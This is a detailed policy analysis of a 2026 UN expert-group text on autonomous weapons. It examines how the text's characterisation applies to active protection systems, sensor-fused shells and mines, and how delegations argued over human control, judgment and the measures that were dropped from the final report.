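Two deaths in more than forty years is a small number for a weapon that has been on hundreds of ships. However, these guns rarely fire, and three of the four accidents happened in exercises, so the total is weak evidence of how often they would cause accidents in a busy battle. Switching them off is also risky. The frigate USS Stark's Phalanx was on standby when an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors.

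### People standing next to the tank

A ship at sea usually has nobody beside it, but a tank in a town may have infantry walking next to it and families in the houses on either side. Feickert reports that interceptors range from small shaped charges to fragmenting warheads like 105-millimetre artillery shells, and that their automatic launch adds to the concern about people nearby. Israel and the United States have tended to choose interceptors that reduce the danger but cannot remove it. There seems to be no public count of the people active protection systems have injured.

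US Army officials told Feickert that the incoming rocket may well do more damage to its surroundings than the small interceptor. This is often true, especially if the rocket would otherwise hit the tank and set off its ammunition. The argument is weaker when the system reacts to something harmless. Feickert notes that battlefield clutter can create false targets, and the Russian RPG-30 launches a small decoy just ahead of its main rocket to make the defence fire too soon.

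*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that this particular object is the one to strike. For Trophy, people can do the third task in advance, since an anti-tank rocket in flight is about as clear a military object as exists. The radar does the other three well enough. But proportionality depends on who is standing nearby, which a radar that looks for fast objects does not measure.

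Sari sees three options when such a judgement has to be made after activation. The system can hand the decision back to a person, make the judgement itself, or hold fire whenever the judgement is needed. The first takes too long when a rocket is fired from 100 metres away. Sari considers the second beyond current technology, and the third would leave the crew unprotected in the streets where attackers can get close.

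Crews deal with this before the rocket appears, by keeping their own infantry at a distance or switching the system off when people are close. Feickert calls this a dilemma, because an enemy can exploit every restriction. These choices are also decisions about human control, so it seems wrong to say that these systems raise no concerns about it. The concern is about when the system should be on rather than about each shot.

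### What Bode and Watts found in 2021

Before their survey of loitering munitions, Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems with automated or autonomous features in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They also looked closely at several disasters, including the Patriot shootdowns. They argued that decades of automation had turned operators into supervisors who often cannot do what their role requires. To exercise meaningful control, an operator has to understand how the system reaches its results, know enough about the situation outside, and have the time and confidence to question what the screen shows. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of this.

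They argued more broadly that navies and armies introduced these systems one at a time, with little public debate, so a very small human role gradually came to seem normal. If they are right, the absence of controversy is poor evidence that human control is adequate, because hardly anybody was asking whether it was.

One of the study's publishers, Drone Wars UK, campaigns against armed drones, and a selection of famous disasters cannot show how often such systems work as intended. In some of the cases, more trust in the machine might have saved lives. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, its computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. But the study does show that a human operator provides little protection if that person cannot judge what the weapon will hit.

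This evidence undermines Norway's reason for covering defensive systems but supports its conclusion. If these systems were as trouble-free as both sides assumed, including them in the description would make little difference. Because some have killed people whom nobody meant to attack, there is more to gain from rules that can apply to them.

If states decide to leave some of these systems out, they could use subparagraph (c) to exclude only those that can engage nothing except munitions a short distance from their own vehicle, and keep Phalanx and Patriot in. The worst mistakes on record came from confusing an aircraft with a missile. A system that cannot engage aircraft cannot make that mistake, although it can still hurt people nearby. States would have to test the limit in the software as well as read it in the manual, because the upper and lower target speeds at which a gun will fire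 are settings that a crew can change.

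## Sensor-fused munitions and mines

Paragraph 25 also seems to cover other weapons of Phalanx's generation. In 1979 the US Navy introduced a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo, and European armies have had artillery shells that find tanks on their own since about 2000. Both weapons can find and destroy a target without artificial intelligence or further help from their crews. China has argued that weapons with such a long history do not belong in the talks.

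### A shell that searches for four seconds

A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases submunitions, smaller explosive devices that scan a small area and fire at an object matching a target profile. Two well-known examples are BONUS, from Sweden and France, and the German SMArt 155. Both fit an ordinary 155-millimetre howitzer and carry two submunitions. An attack with BONUS goes like this:

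1. The gun crew enters the coordinates of a place up to 35 kilometres away and fires.
2. A timer opens the shell above that place and releases the submunitions.
3. Each submunition falls at about 45 metres a second and spins about 15 times a second. Its sensors point down at an angle, so they sweep a circle that shrinks as it falls.
4. Infrared sensors and a laser look for an object with the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle.
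5. If an object matches, the warhead explodes and turns a metal disc into a slug that pierces the vehicle's roof. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself.

Each submunition can scan up to 32,000 square metres, a circle with a radius of about 100 metres. A sensor tilted 30 degrees from the vertical would trace such a circle from a height of 175 metres. The submunition drops three metres with each turn, so each sweep lies about 1.7 metres inside the last. A tank is more than three metres wide, so it is unlikely to fall between sweeps. The search takes 3.9 seconds. SMArt 155 falls more slowly, under a parachute, and also uses radar, but its search lasts only seconds too.

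The first three questions drawn from paragraph 25 are easy to answer for this shell. The system includes the gun, the shell and the submunitions. It can identify, select and engage a vehicle by itself, and the slug can kill the people inside.

The classification therefore depends on whether the attackers determined the specific target or group of targets. If a drone operator sees three parked self-propelled guns and the crew fires at them, the attack falls outside the characterization, even though the submunitions pick which guns to hit. If the crew fires at a wood because enemy armour often hides in woods, the characterization covers the attack.

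Armies also use these shells against artillery that nobody has seen. A radar tracks an incoming shell and calculates where it came from, and a battery fires back. The officer who orders the reply has arguably determined a specific target, because "the gun that fired from that field a minute ago" describes one particular gun by its place and history. But gun crews often drive off after firing, and the reply may take more than a minute to arrive. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour gets from the centre of the search circle to its edge in 12 seconds, so if the crew drove off promptly, the gun will be outside the circle when the officer fires five minutes later.

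The small circle makes mistakes less likely. The five-kilometre box in the Brimstone example contained fifty vehicles that were not tanks, or two per square kilometre. In the same countryside, the circle searched by one BONUS submunition would contain an average of 0.064 such vehicles. If the submunition correctly rejects 98 per cent of them, it would mistake one for a tank about once in 800 searches. The risk is higher near a car park or a main road.

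A longer flight makes it harder to know which group of vehicles the submunitions will find. CNAS (2021) describes an American missile designed to carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles (about 300 kilometres) and release them over a group of vehicles that people had selected. Each submunition would then select its own target. If the missile took five minutes to arrive, a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour would have moved 2.5 kilometres.

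These munitions also do not always work as designed. The American CBU-105 bomb releases forty small sensor-fused warheads, which are supposed to destroy themselves if they detect no target. After the Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen, Human Rights Watch found canisters on the ground with unexploded warheads still attached.

### A torpedo that waits for months

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an American anti-submarine mine. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid it in deep water, where an anchor held a capsule containing a torpedo. Sensors on the capsule picked up the sound of passing vessels, and its electronics compared it with a profile that excluded surface ships. When the sound matched a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed on the submarine with its own sonar.

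The mine's commonly quoted detection range is about one kilometre, which gives an area of 3.1 square kilometres, roughly a hundred times the area a BONUS submunition scans. The mine could stay active for weeks or months, and half a year is about four million times as long as the submunition's four-second search.

The characterization plainly covers CAPTOR in normal use. The mine and its torpedo operate together and perform all three functions, and a submarine has a crew. The sailors who lay the mine choose a class of target and a place, but they do not know which submarine will pass, so their choice is not enough for the exclusion in subparagraph (a).

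The long active time also gives the mine many more chances to attack the wrong target. If a neutral country's submarine passes within range once a month, and the mine correctly rejects it 98 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong attack over six months is about 11 per cent. The war may also end while the mine is still active.

A navy could take such a mine out of the category by recording one particular submarine and setting the mine to respond only to that sound, because its personnel would then have determined the specific target. The exclusion would apply even if the attack came five months later. Brazil's proposal to require personnel to determine the time and circumstances as well would have kept this mine in the category. New Zealand found the exclusion ambiguous and wanted a narrow reading under which these weapons would not be "exempt from otherwise relevant safeguards",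 according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August.

### A mine that recognises nothing

An anti-vehicle pressure mine is much simpler. It lies under a road until something heavy enough, often 150 kilograms or more, presses its plate down and sets off the fuse. Both tanks and school buses are heavy enough to do this.

The ICRC's definition covers this purely mechanical mine, but the characterization probably does not, because it is a stretch to say that the mine identifies a target. One could describe the weight needed to set it off as a target profile with a single number, and a Harpoon missile's profile may not be much more elaborate. But the Harpoon's radar measures an echo and its electronics compare the result with settings, while the vehicle's weight works the mine's fuse directly, without any measurement or comparison.

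| | BONUS submunition | CAPTOR | Anti-vehicle pressure mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in which an object can trigger it | 32,000 square metres | About 3 million square metres | Less than one square metre |
| Active time | About 4 seconds | Weeks to months | Often years |
| What it responds to | Heat and shape | Sound | Weight |
| Classification | Outside if people determined the specific target or group; otherwise covered | Covered in normal use | Probably outside |

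Many mines fall between CAPTOR and the pressure mine. Some sea mines combine magnetic and acoustic sensors and explode only when the readings match a certain kind of ship. These mines identify targets much as CAPTOR does. Others have a ship counter, which lets a set number of vessels pass and sets off the mine under the next one. The counter determines which ship the mine destroys but does not distinguish between kinds of ship.

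Russia's PTKM-1R combines a land mine with a sensor-fused munition. When its ground sensors detect an approaching vehicle, it launches a submunition that scans for the vehicle from the air and fires down at it. This final search is as brief as a BONUS submunition's, but the mine may have waited days before starting it, so counting only the search time would make the weapon look much easier to control than it is.

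### The existing rules on mines

Mines already have more rules of their own than most weapons, but the rules do not cover them evenly:

- The Convention's amended protocol on mines (1996) applies to land mines. It forbids indiscriminate use and requires the parties to record where they lay mines and to clear them after the fighting. Anti-vehicle mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must, as far as feasible, destroy or neutralise themselves. The protocol expressly leaves out anti-ship mines at sea.
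- The 1997 mine ban treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off, but not those designed for vehicles. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it.
- The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers sea mines that explode on contact. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and states must do their utmost to remove their mines when a war ends. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

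CAPTOR does not explode on contact, so most of the 1907 rules do not apply to it, but the rule on torpedoes does. The general law of war, including the duties of distinction and precaution, applies in full.

Almost no rules apply specifically to sensor-fused shells, because the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which might have banned them, exempts some munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. To qualify, each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and be able to both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. BONUS and SMArt 155 meet these conditions, but the CBU-105 does not because it carries forty warheads and each is too light.

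### China's case for leaving old weapons out

On 31 August 2026, China's delegate told the Group that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time, or conventional weapons that international law already regulates. According to the UN transcript, he warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back future technology.

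This view has some merit. The mandate refers to emerging technologies, and CNAS traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades. An army that has fired a type of shell for 25 years may reasonably object when diplomats call it an emerging technology. Two sets of rules for the same mine could also conflict, for example if they set different deadlines for its self-destruction.

But neither of China's criteria works very well. Almost every weapon is subject to the general law of war, so "already regulated" would exclude nearly everything unless it means regulated by a specific treaty. That reading excludes the land mine with a pressure plate, which the characterization probably leaves out anyway. It does not clearly exclude CAPTOR, and it does not exclude the shell, which the cluster munitions treaty deliberately exempts.

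Excluding weapons by age would remove all three, but China did not say how old a weapon has to be, or what happens when an army modernises it. The US Navy has retired CAPTOR and has been developing a successor, Hammerhead, that works on the same principle with a newer torpedo. Hammerhead could count as an old type of weapon or as a new product. A government could also put new recognition software into an old mine and claim the mine was still old. The age of a design does not affect how many months the mine spends among passing ships.

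China also worried that the first sentence of subparagraph (a) would cover ordinary missiles, and wanted to delete that sentence. Without it, a navy could argue that CAPTOR's designers had chosen its targets when they programmed it to respond to submarines.

### Neutral about technology, and not yet a ban

France and Chile had answered China that same morning, when they supported a technology-neutral description and distinguished between covering a weapon and prohibiting it. Sweden and Nigeria also praised the text for its neutrality. Under a neutral description, a shell with simple electronics and a drone with a neural network are classified the same way if they perform the same functions. The description also remains usable as technology changes.

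A year earlier, when France asked for the characterization to remain "wide reaching", several delegations had also said that including a weapon in it does not ban that weapon (Varella, 2025, *Make It or Break It*).

The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach from China's. In a submission to the UN, it said that its definition came from a survey of American military practice and was intended to describe weapons such as Phalanx, which had been in use for decades. Washington can include them because its directive exempts many defensive systems from senior review. But the United States has not been entirely consistent about old weapons either, since the same directive excludes mines.

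Covering a weapon does not prohibit it, but that may not reassure China. Sri Lanka also called the characterization neutral, yet said in the same statement that it must link directly to clear prohibitions, including an unconditional ban on systems that target people. Governments that own covered weapons can expect others to propose rules for those weapons. China can block any rule it cannot accept, because the talks require consensus. The prospect of such rules is a stronger reason to argue about them than to exclude from the discussion a mine that can wait for months.

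### How subparagraph (c) changed

States that want to exempt a type of weapon can use subparagraph (c). In September 2025, its predecessor was a separate paragraph in the first part of the rolling text. Varella called it the "exclusion clause" and suggested that states could use it for weapons that the description covered by accident.

A subparagraph in the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 left room for future understandings, changes to the characterization and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but did not mention including more types. By 31 August 2026, Sweden and Pakistan were describing a version that allowed for inclusion as well as exclusion. The Chair's August suggestions had changed only one word in paragraph 25, so the reference to inclusion must have been added between December and the June draft.

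The change makes the clause more balanced, since a state can now cite it to seek a wider description as well as a narrower one. But the clause does not exclude anything by itself. Unless every party agrees otherwise, CAPTOR remains covered and the pressure mine probably remains outside the description.

China has not lost its argument for leaving old weapons out. According to the United Nations transcript, the understandings that the Chair, In den Bosch, recorded on 4 September did not mention how long a weapon had existed. A week later, China welcomed the report and supported developing rules for "emerging technologies", the phrase it had used to make that argument.

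If states want an exemption, the cluster munitions treaty is a better model than a cut-off date because an inspector can largely check its conditions on the munition itself. A similar exemption here could cover munitions that search a few hectares for a few seconds and then destroy themselves. The time limit would have to include time spent waiting for a target as well as the final scan, or the PTKM-1R would qualify along with BONUS.

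## The human judgment and control asked of systems that are covered

Unless states agree on such an exemption, a shell or mine that fits the characterization comes under the rest of the September report. Under the report's two tiers, states must not use some systems at all and may use the others only with control and human judgment. Neither tier seems to create new law. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September that "must" in the text reflects obligations states already have, and applies to each state only as far as its own obligations go. No other delegation spoke against this.

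Paragraph 25 kept its number through the last drafts, but the paragraphs on control were renumbered. The measures for exercising control were in paragraph 36 in July, paragraph 38 on 1 September and paragraph 37 on 3 September. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye cited paragraph 36(d) for one of these measures and paragraph 37 for legal reviews. Delegations kept changing the text that evening, so the adopted numbers are probably close to these but may differ slightly. A week later, many delegations told the committee preparing the Review Conference which parts of the text had been kept and which had been lost.

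### Systems that states must not use

The adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and Human Rights Watch counted this restriction among the text's positive elements. It adds little, because the law already forbids such weapons. For example, a drone that attacked the first object it detected would be illegal regardless of the Group's work.

The July draft was more specific, prohibiting in paragraph 32 the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC listed this prohibition among the elements that states had to keep. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil and the ICRC told the preparatory committee that the final text lacks it. The Chair, In den Bosch, did not mention paragraph 32 when he went through the main changes in his draft of 3 September, so the prohibition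 probably disappeared in the last day and a half.

Suppose an army has a munition that finds tanks reliably in open country but has never been tested in a town. Because the munition can comply with the law in some places, a ban on systems that cannot comply does not cover it. Under the July wording, a commander who could not anticipate what it would hit in a town was clearly not to use it there. She can still reach that conclusion from the general rule against indiscriminate attacks, but an officer who wants to use the munition has more room to argue that it is allowed.

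In den Bosch had already deleted another prohibition, the former paragraph 34, from the draft of 3 September. In the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

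The report also contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC had requested in August as a new paragraph 35 *bis*. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It feared, too, that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

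British campaigners popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. "Meaningful" was meant to rule out cases in which a person presses a button without knowing what will follow. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) still uses the phrase and treats users' understanding of a system as a key component of such control. The American directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not mention control.

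The Group's later wording seems to combine the two. Reaching Critical Will's list of 2025 documents includes a background paper the Chair submitted on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of control to depend on the situation.

| Date | Wording | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | "meaningful human control" | The campaigners' standard, which Belgium and other states shared |
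| 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgment comes in, and the amount of control varies |
| July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | No adjective, but a clarification that this need not mean constant direct control |
| 1 September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | The order is reversed, so "human" no longer stands before "control" |
| 4 September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | The Group adopts the reversed order |

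In March 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Group that human judgment and control "must be retained in every use of force", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. In the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36 of the July draft, which covers the human role. By then the argument was about whether "judgment" or "control" should come first.

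### What the reversed order was for

The United Kingdom supported the new order because it regards judgment and control as different, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. People exercise judgment, for example about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. States then put that judgment into effect through measures of control, which can apply to soldiers, to the weapon or to the place where it operates. A commander who decides that a munition may search a valley only until farm workers arrive at eight is exercising judgment. The timer that ends the search is a measure of control, as are the crew's training and the tests that showed the timer works.

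Israel wanted the change because it thought that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, invites people to infer a duty of ongoing control while the system operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and switch it on.

Pakistan preferred the old order, with judgment before control, because people use judgment to determine what the law requires and then control to carry it out. Its delegate also warned that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. The concern was plausible, since Finland's delegate said in the same debate that a system's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort an attack, when arguing about the point after which people no longer can. Such a function is not human control, although it may save lives.

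Sri Lanka argued for putting judgment first because criminal liability for a war crime depends on what a person knew and intended, so a text about technical control might make it harder to hold a commander responsible. China also asked for the old wording, but it saw human control as the core and judgment as part of it.

Norway called even "human judgment and control" a major concession, but it would accept the new word order if the surrounding paragraphs kept people in a position to direct and limit the weapon. Greece and Colombia could accept it because the next sentence of the draft made clear that people exercise the control. Their reading seems right, and it means the reversal changed less than either side feared. France later told the preparatory committee that the adopted report reaffirms human control over these systems, and Italy said that control is "exercised directly or indirectly",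 according to the United Nations transcript.

### Direct control, indirect control and the time after launch

The harder dispute was over what people must still be able to do once a weapon is operating. In the draft of 1 September, people exercised control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with humanitarian law.

Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this with one honest determination before launch, whatever the system did later. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful commander may still have no means of stopping the weapon. Norway shared this concern and pointed to the duty of constant care for civilians, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel disliked the phrase because it might require a human determination for each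 use, which Israel said the law does not demand.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control and was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return.

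Norway answered that Ireland's words don't require constant control, only that when the law calls for a judgment, people can apply the result to the system at that moment. This principle is sensible and deals with Singapore's example, because the crew of an air-defence gun makes its judgment before switching the gun on. But "throughout the operation" does sound like a demand for a permanent link, so a delegation that opposed one had reason to want other words.

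The United States understood the concern that hours might pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's effect. It suggested a separate measure under which people would, "to the extent feasible", redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the system and intervene. This measure would help when a radio link exists, but an army that chose to buy a munition without one could say that intervention was not feasible. The wording would therefore do little about the weapons that prompted the concern.

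Sri Lanka took the strictest position, arguing for real-time control and calling the word "indirectly" a loophole that would reduce control to programming before the mission. Türkiye took the opposite view on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Few delegations would have disputed that control need not be constant and direct. Ireland, Norway and Pakistan had all accepted this, and the ICRC had said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not always mean controlling the weapon itself. Russia went further than Türkiye, arguing that each state should choose its own forms of control.

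Cuba regretted that the adopted text lacked meaningful human judgment and control "throughout the life cycle", from design to use. It wanted human control at every stage, so good testing could not make up for a commander who cannot limit the weapon once it is in use. The United Kingdom also favoured a life-cycle approach, but it counted early measures, such as rules on who may operate a system, towards the control that the law requires.

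### Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

Delegations also disagreed on whether the listed measures should be mandatory or optional. Bangladesh, Belgium and Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory. Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list, and Australia could not support wording that required all of them in all circumstances. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum because they set no maximum area or search time. Norway thought the Chair's introductory sentence was clever because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

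The United States considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect only how thorough they are. Other measures, such as intervening during an attack, are sometimes impossible.

The draft of 1 September said that those responsible for using a system "can" limit its effects, including through limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of the operation. The United States, which usually asked for looser wording, found "can" too weak because being able to limit the harm is not enough to satisfy the law. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of target because it considered the others too restrictive for varied battlefields.

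On 3 September In den Bosch described one of the measures as essentially the language of the Group's 2023 report. He presumably meant the measure on limits, because that report already told states to limit target types, duration, geographical scope and scale when necessary. None of the delegations that listed specific losses from the text a week later mentioned these limits, so they probably remained in some form. But the ICRC said the final report restates general rules instead of giving developers and users specific operational guidance.

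Two more precise limits had already been removed. One, in drafts up to December 2025, restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted this limit restored, and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but unlike a tank, it can become a civilian object again overnight. A weapon that still has the bus's description the next morning may strike it when it is full of ordinary passengers.

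The Chair had also removed a limit on the number of engagements, which the broader phrase "scale of operation" was meant to cover. Denmark welcomed the change. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, and the ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same that morning. Norway explained that an operator could allow a system a few attacks and then have to authorise it again, which is easy to understand and check. A limit on "scale" leaves the operator to work out whether the number of engagements matters.

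### Changes to the mission and the ability to stop it

Another draft measure would have prevented a system from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. If a commander sent a munition to search one valley for tanks, it could not move on to the next valley or start attacking lorries on its own.

Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be anyone, including a manufacturer's employee approving a change from an office, and proposed "a human operating the system". Israel would have banned only changes that violate humanitarian law, because a system may lawfully adapt within limits that people set beforehand. The United States called the measure problematic in practice and in law, and China also had concerns.

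In den Bosch changed "substantially" to "material" on 3 September, and Türkiye still referred to the measure as paragraph 36(d) on the afternoon of the 4th. A week later, Norway said the requirement for human authorisation had not made it into the final text. France listed limits on such changes among the subjects experts still had to discuss. The measure therefore seems to have been removed, or to have lost its central requirement, in the last few hours.

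This gap is also serious for the exclusion in paragraph 25. A person may choose one lorry, and the system may switch to another after losing the first behind trees. A clear rule on human authorisation would have made that switch a breach, regardless of how an army classified the original attack.

Deactivation was less disputed in principle. The draft required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise a system "in a timely manner". The United States replied that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits, and proposed deactivation, where feasible, once a system no longer serves its military purpose. It took that idea from the Convention's protocol on mines. China preferred that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction as needed, and noted that some small systems already switch off when they lose their connection. No delegation named deactivation among the losses either.

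### Legal review, testing and what operators understand

Paragraph 37 concerns legal reviews, in which a state checks before using a new weapon whether it would break the law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to conduct these reviews. Türkiye, which is not a party to that protocol, said it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

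The adopted text does not settle when a state must review a system again after modifying it. Ireland was disappointed by this, and France and the United States listed it as unfinished work. The question matters more for these weapons than for a rifle because a software update can change what a weapon recognises without changing anything an inspector can see.

The July draft called for testing and evaluation in realistic and variable environments. Mexico argued on 2 September that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) transcript. Mexico could also accept the ICRC's suggestion of "representative" tests. France later said the technical characteristics of tests were among the elements missing from the report.

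The detail of a testing requirement is important because a requirement simply to test would not distinguish between trials in one setting and trials in several. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a seeker mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake. If they carry out all 300 on dry roads in summer, the result is weak evidence of how the seeker would perform in snow, smoke or a crowded market.

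The July draft also required the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be predictable and reliable, and a system's operation to be traceable and explainable. On 3 September the Chair tried to keep these terms by adding clarifications, but none of the terms are in the final text. According to his summary, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances "can be understood".

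He had changed that wording too, because it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands something. That difficulty is real, but the new standard is lower. An army could arguably meet it with a clear manual, even if the operator had not read it. Norway said that the text highlights the need to reduce bias, which can come from unbalanced training data. A related problem is that operators tend to trust machines too readily, and a good manual does not prevent this.

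### What the Group removed and who regretted it

| Removed | Delegations that regretted it or called it unfinished |
|---|---|
| Former paragraph 34, on manufacturing among other things | Austria, Belgium, Brazil |
| Prohibition on systems whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit | Brazil, ICRC |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway; Mexico on predictability and traceability |
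| Human authorisation of material changes to the mission | Norway, France |
| Legal review after modification | Ireland, France, United States |
| Ethical considerations | Cuba, Ireland, Panama |

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The American delegate told the preparatory committee that the Group simply needed more time on subjects such as modified systems. The Group did have very little time, but lack of time was not the only obstacle, because the United States had objected to the measure on mission parameters throughout the months before the session.

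Human Rights Watch also said that the final text had narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone. This may slightly overstate the change, because Brazil and In den Bosch both described the control requirement as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway had understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

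Delegations disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach, which combines prohibitions and regulations, remained in the text. France and Spain welcomed the combination, while Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect it. Both views are understandable, because the text contains both tiers but its prohibitions mostly repeat existing law.

### The measures applied to two weapons

The first weapon is a hypothetical loitering munition that searches an area 20 kilometres on each side for six hours and attacks anything that looks like a military lorry. It has no radio link after launch. The second is a tank's active protection system, which fires at incoming rockets and is probably covered. The table includes some measures that the Group debated but did not adopt, because the 2027 talks may return to them.

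| Measure | Loitering munition | Active protection system |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The commander has to narrow the profile | Met by design, if it accepts only fast objects about to hit the tank |
| Duration | The search has to end while her information is still good | The crew decides when to switch it on |
| Area | She has to shrink it | Met by design, though the area moves with the tank |
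| Number of engagements (dropped) | Met by design, since it can strike only once | A low limit would leave the tank undefended |
| Human approval of changes (dropped) | Matters if the software can widen its search | Matters if software can alter the speed settings |
| Deactivation | A timer has to do it | The crew can switch it off before a rocket comes, but not in time afterwards |
| Legal review and testing | Has to cover other vehicles and kinds of terrain | Has to cover false alarms and fragments |
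| Understanding | What else looks like a military lorry | Who is in danger beside the tank |

Limits on target, time and area greatly change the munition's mission. At two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, an area of 400 square kilometres contains 800 of them. Software that correctly rejects 98 per cent would mistake an average of 16 for military lorries. If the commander shrinks the area to a square two kilometres on each side, it contains eight civilian vehicles, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.16. She could instead keep the large area but restrict the target profile to a distinctive missile launcher. If the software then rejects 99.9 per cent of civilian vehicles, it would mistake an average of 0.8 for the launcher.

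The length of the search in the original plan increases the number of errors. If the traffic changes completely every hour, some 4,800 civilian vehicles pass through the large area in six hours, and the software would mistake 96 of them for targets. The commander can prevent most of these errors before launch, but she can't intervene afterwards because the munition has no communications link and only its timer can end the search.

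Engineers design an active protection system to engage a narrow set of targets in a small area, so limits on targets and area require little more of the crew. But however the requirement for human control is worded, the crew has no time to intervene against a rocket fired at close range. They have to exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide whether to have the system on. Testing and understanding the system therefore matter more than being able to call off a shot, because a crew that does not know how far the fragments fly cannot make that decision well.

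### Long flights towards a target that a person chose

These measures apply only to covered systems. If a commander selects a radar lorry and a munition waits six hours before striking it, the exclusion in paragraph 25 may take that attack out of the category. Critics can fairly object that the report then contains no standard of control for the attack, even though nobody knows in advance who will be near the lorry when the munition strikes.

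The usual reply is that humanitarian law still applies, including the duty to call off an attack that would do excessive harm, but an operator can carry out that duty only while watching the attack. If the munition has no link to an operator, nobody can learn after launch that the harm would be excessive. Preventing that harm then depends on the precautions the commander took beforehand, and the law doesn't set how many hours those precautions remain sufficient.

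For now, the exclusion takes less protection from civilians than it might seem to, because the adopted measures go only a little beyond existing law. It would have mattered more if the Group had kept the prohibition on unpredictable effects and the rule on mission changes, and it will matter more if the Group writes stricter measures in 2027 and 2028.

Reviews and tests can also address part of the problem if states apply them to every munition that can find and attack targets by itself. An army would then know how its munition behaves after six hours, even if it uses that munition only against targets that commanders have picked.

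A limit on search time could work the same way. States could apply it to any system that has the three functions and can kill, whoever chose the target in a particular attack. The limit would cover the lorry in the orchard at noon without changing paragraph 25. It would still need consensus, and the states that argued for keeping fire-and-forget weapons out would want it to be long enough for a missile that takes seventeen minutes to reach a ship.
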